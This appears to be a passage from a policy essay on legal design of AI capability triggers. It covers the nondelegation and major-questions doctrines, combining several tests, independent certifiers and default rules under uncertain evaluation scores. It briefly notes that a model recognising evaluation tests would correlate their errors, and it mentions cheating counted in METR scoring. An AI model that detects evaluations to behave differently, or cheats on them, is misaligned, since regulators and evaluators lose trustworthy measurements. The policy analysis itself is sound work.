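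Since *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court has tested whether Congress gave the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is usually easy to satisfy. The court has struck down federal laws for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935, and it upheld a telephone subsidy programme under it in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

Newer decisions about how to read statutes may be a bigger obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. If Congress told an agency to restrict AI models once they became "too dangerous" without defining the term, a company could ask a judge to decide what it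 meant.

Congress would be safer if it specified the capability, the evidence and the duty, and left an official to find the facts. But a test that Congress wrote into the statute in 2027 might be useless by 2029. Congress could instead state what the test must measure and expressly let the agency replace the test.

A developer could also challenge a law that automatically imposed a duty based on a private evaluator's finding. It could cite *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court rejected a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. The AI law would be easier to defend if an official had to accept or reject the finding before the duty applied.

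### Building a better trigger

A law can use several conditions, so that one bad measurement doesn't decide the result. Suppose it uses three tests with independent errors, each of which catches 70 per cent of dangerous models but also flags 10 per cent of safe ones.

| The duty begins if a model fails | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test | 97 per cent | 27 per cent |
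| At least two tests | 78 per cent | 3 per cent |
| All three tests | 34 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

It makes sense for a light duty, such as sending a report, to take effect when any one of the three tests triggers it. For a more burdensome duty, such as delaying a release, legislators might require two. But if a model can recognise all three tests, their errors won't be independent. At least one condition should therefore depend on something the model can't easily influence, such as the amount of computing used in training or an incident outside the company.

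The certifier should also be independent. An agency could choose the evaluator, give it access to the developer's internal records and let it report without the developer's approval. This wouldn't solve the scoring problem, since an honest evaluator could still get 11.3 or 71 hours, but it would stop the developer from choosing between the two results.

Legislators can make the choice of scoring method matter less by deciding who benefits from uncertainty. If the duty took effect unless the evaluator's whole confidence interval was below 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would trigger it under all three scoring methods, because even the standard method's interval extends to 40 hours. If the duty took effect only when the whole interval was above 24 hours, the model would avoid it under both methods for which METR published an interval. Under either rule, counting cheating as failure and discarding it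 would lead to the same result for this model.

A rule that tightens by default when good evidence is lacking also gives developers a reason to improve the tests, since a more precise result could release them from the duty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to Crowell & Moring, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up a safety agency. Developers would then have a strong interest in seeing the agency created, but they could not end the pause themselves, and a deadlocked Congress could prolong it indefinitely.

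Karnofsky points out that probably no one will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. If a law required such proof, its default would amount to a permanent ban. A strict default is therefore easier to justify for duties that developers could live with for years, such as outside testing and better security, than for a halt to development.
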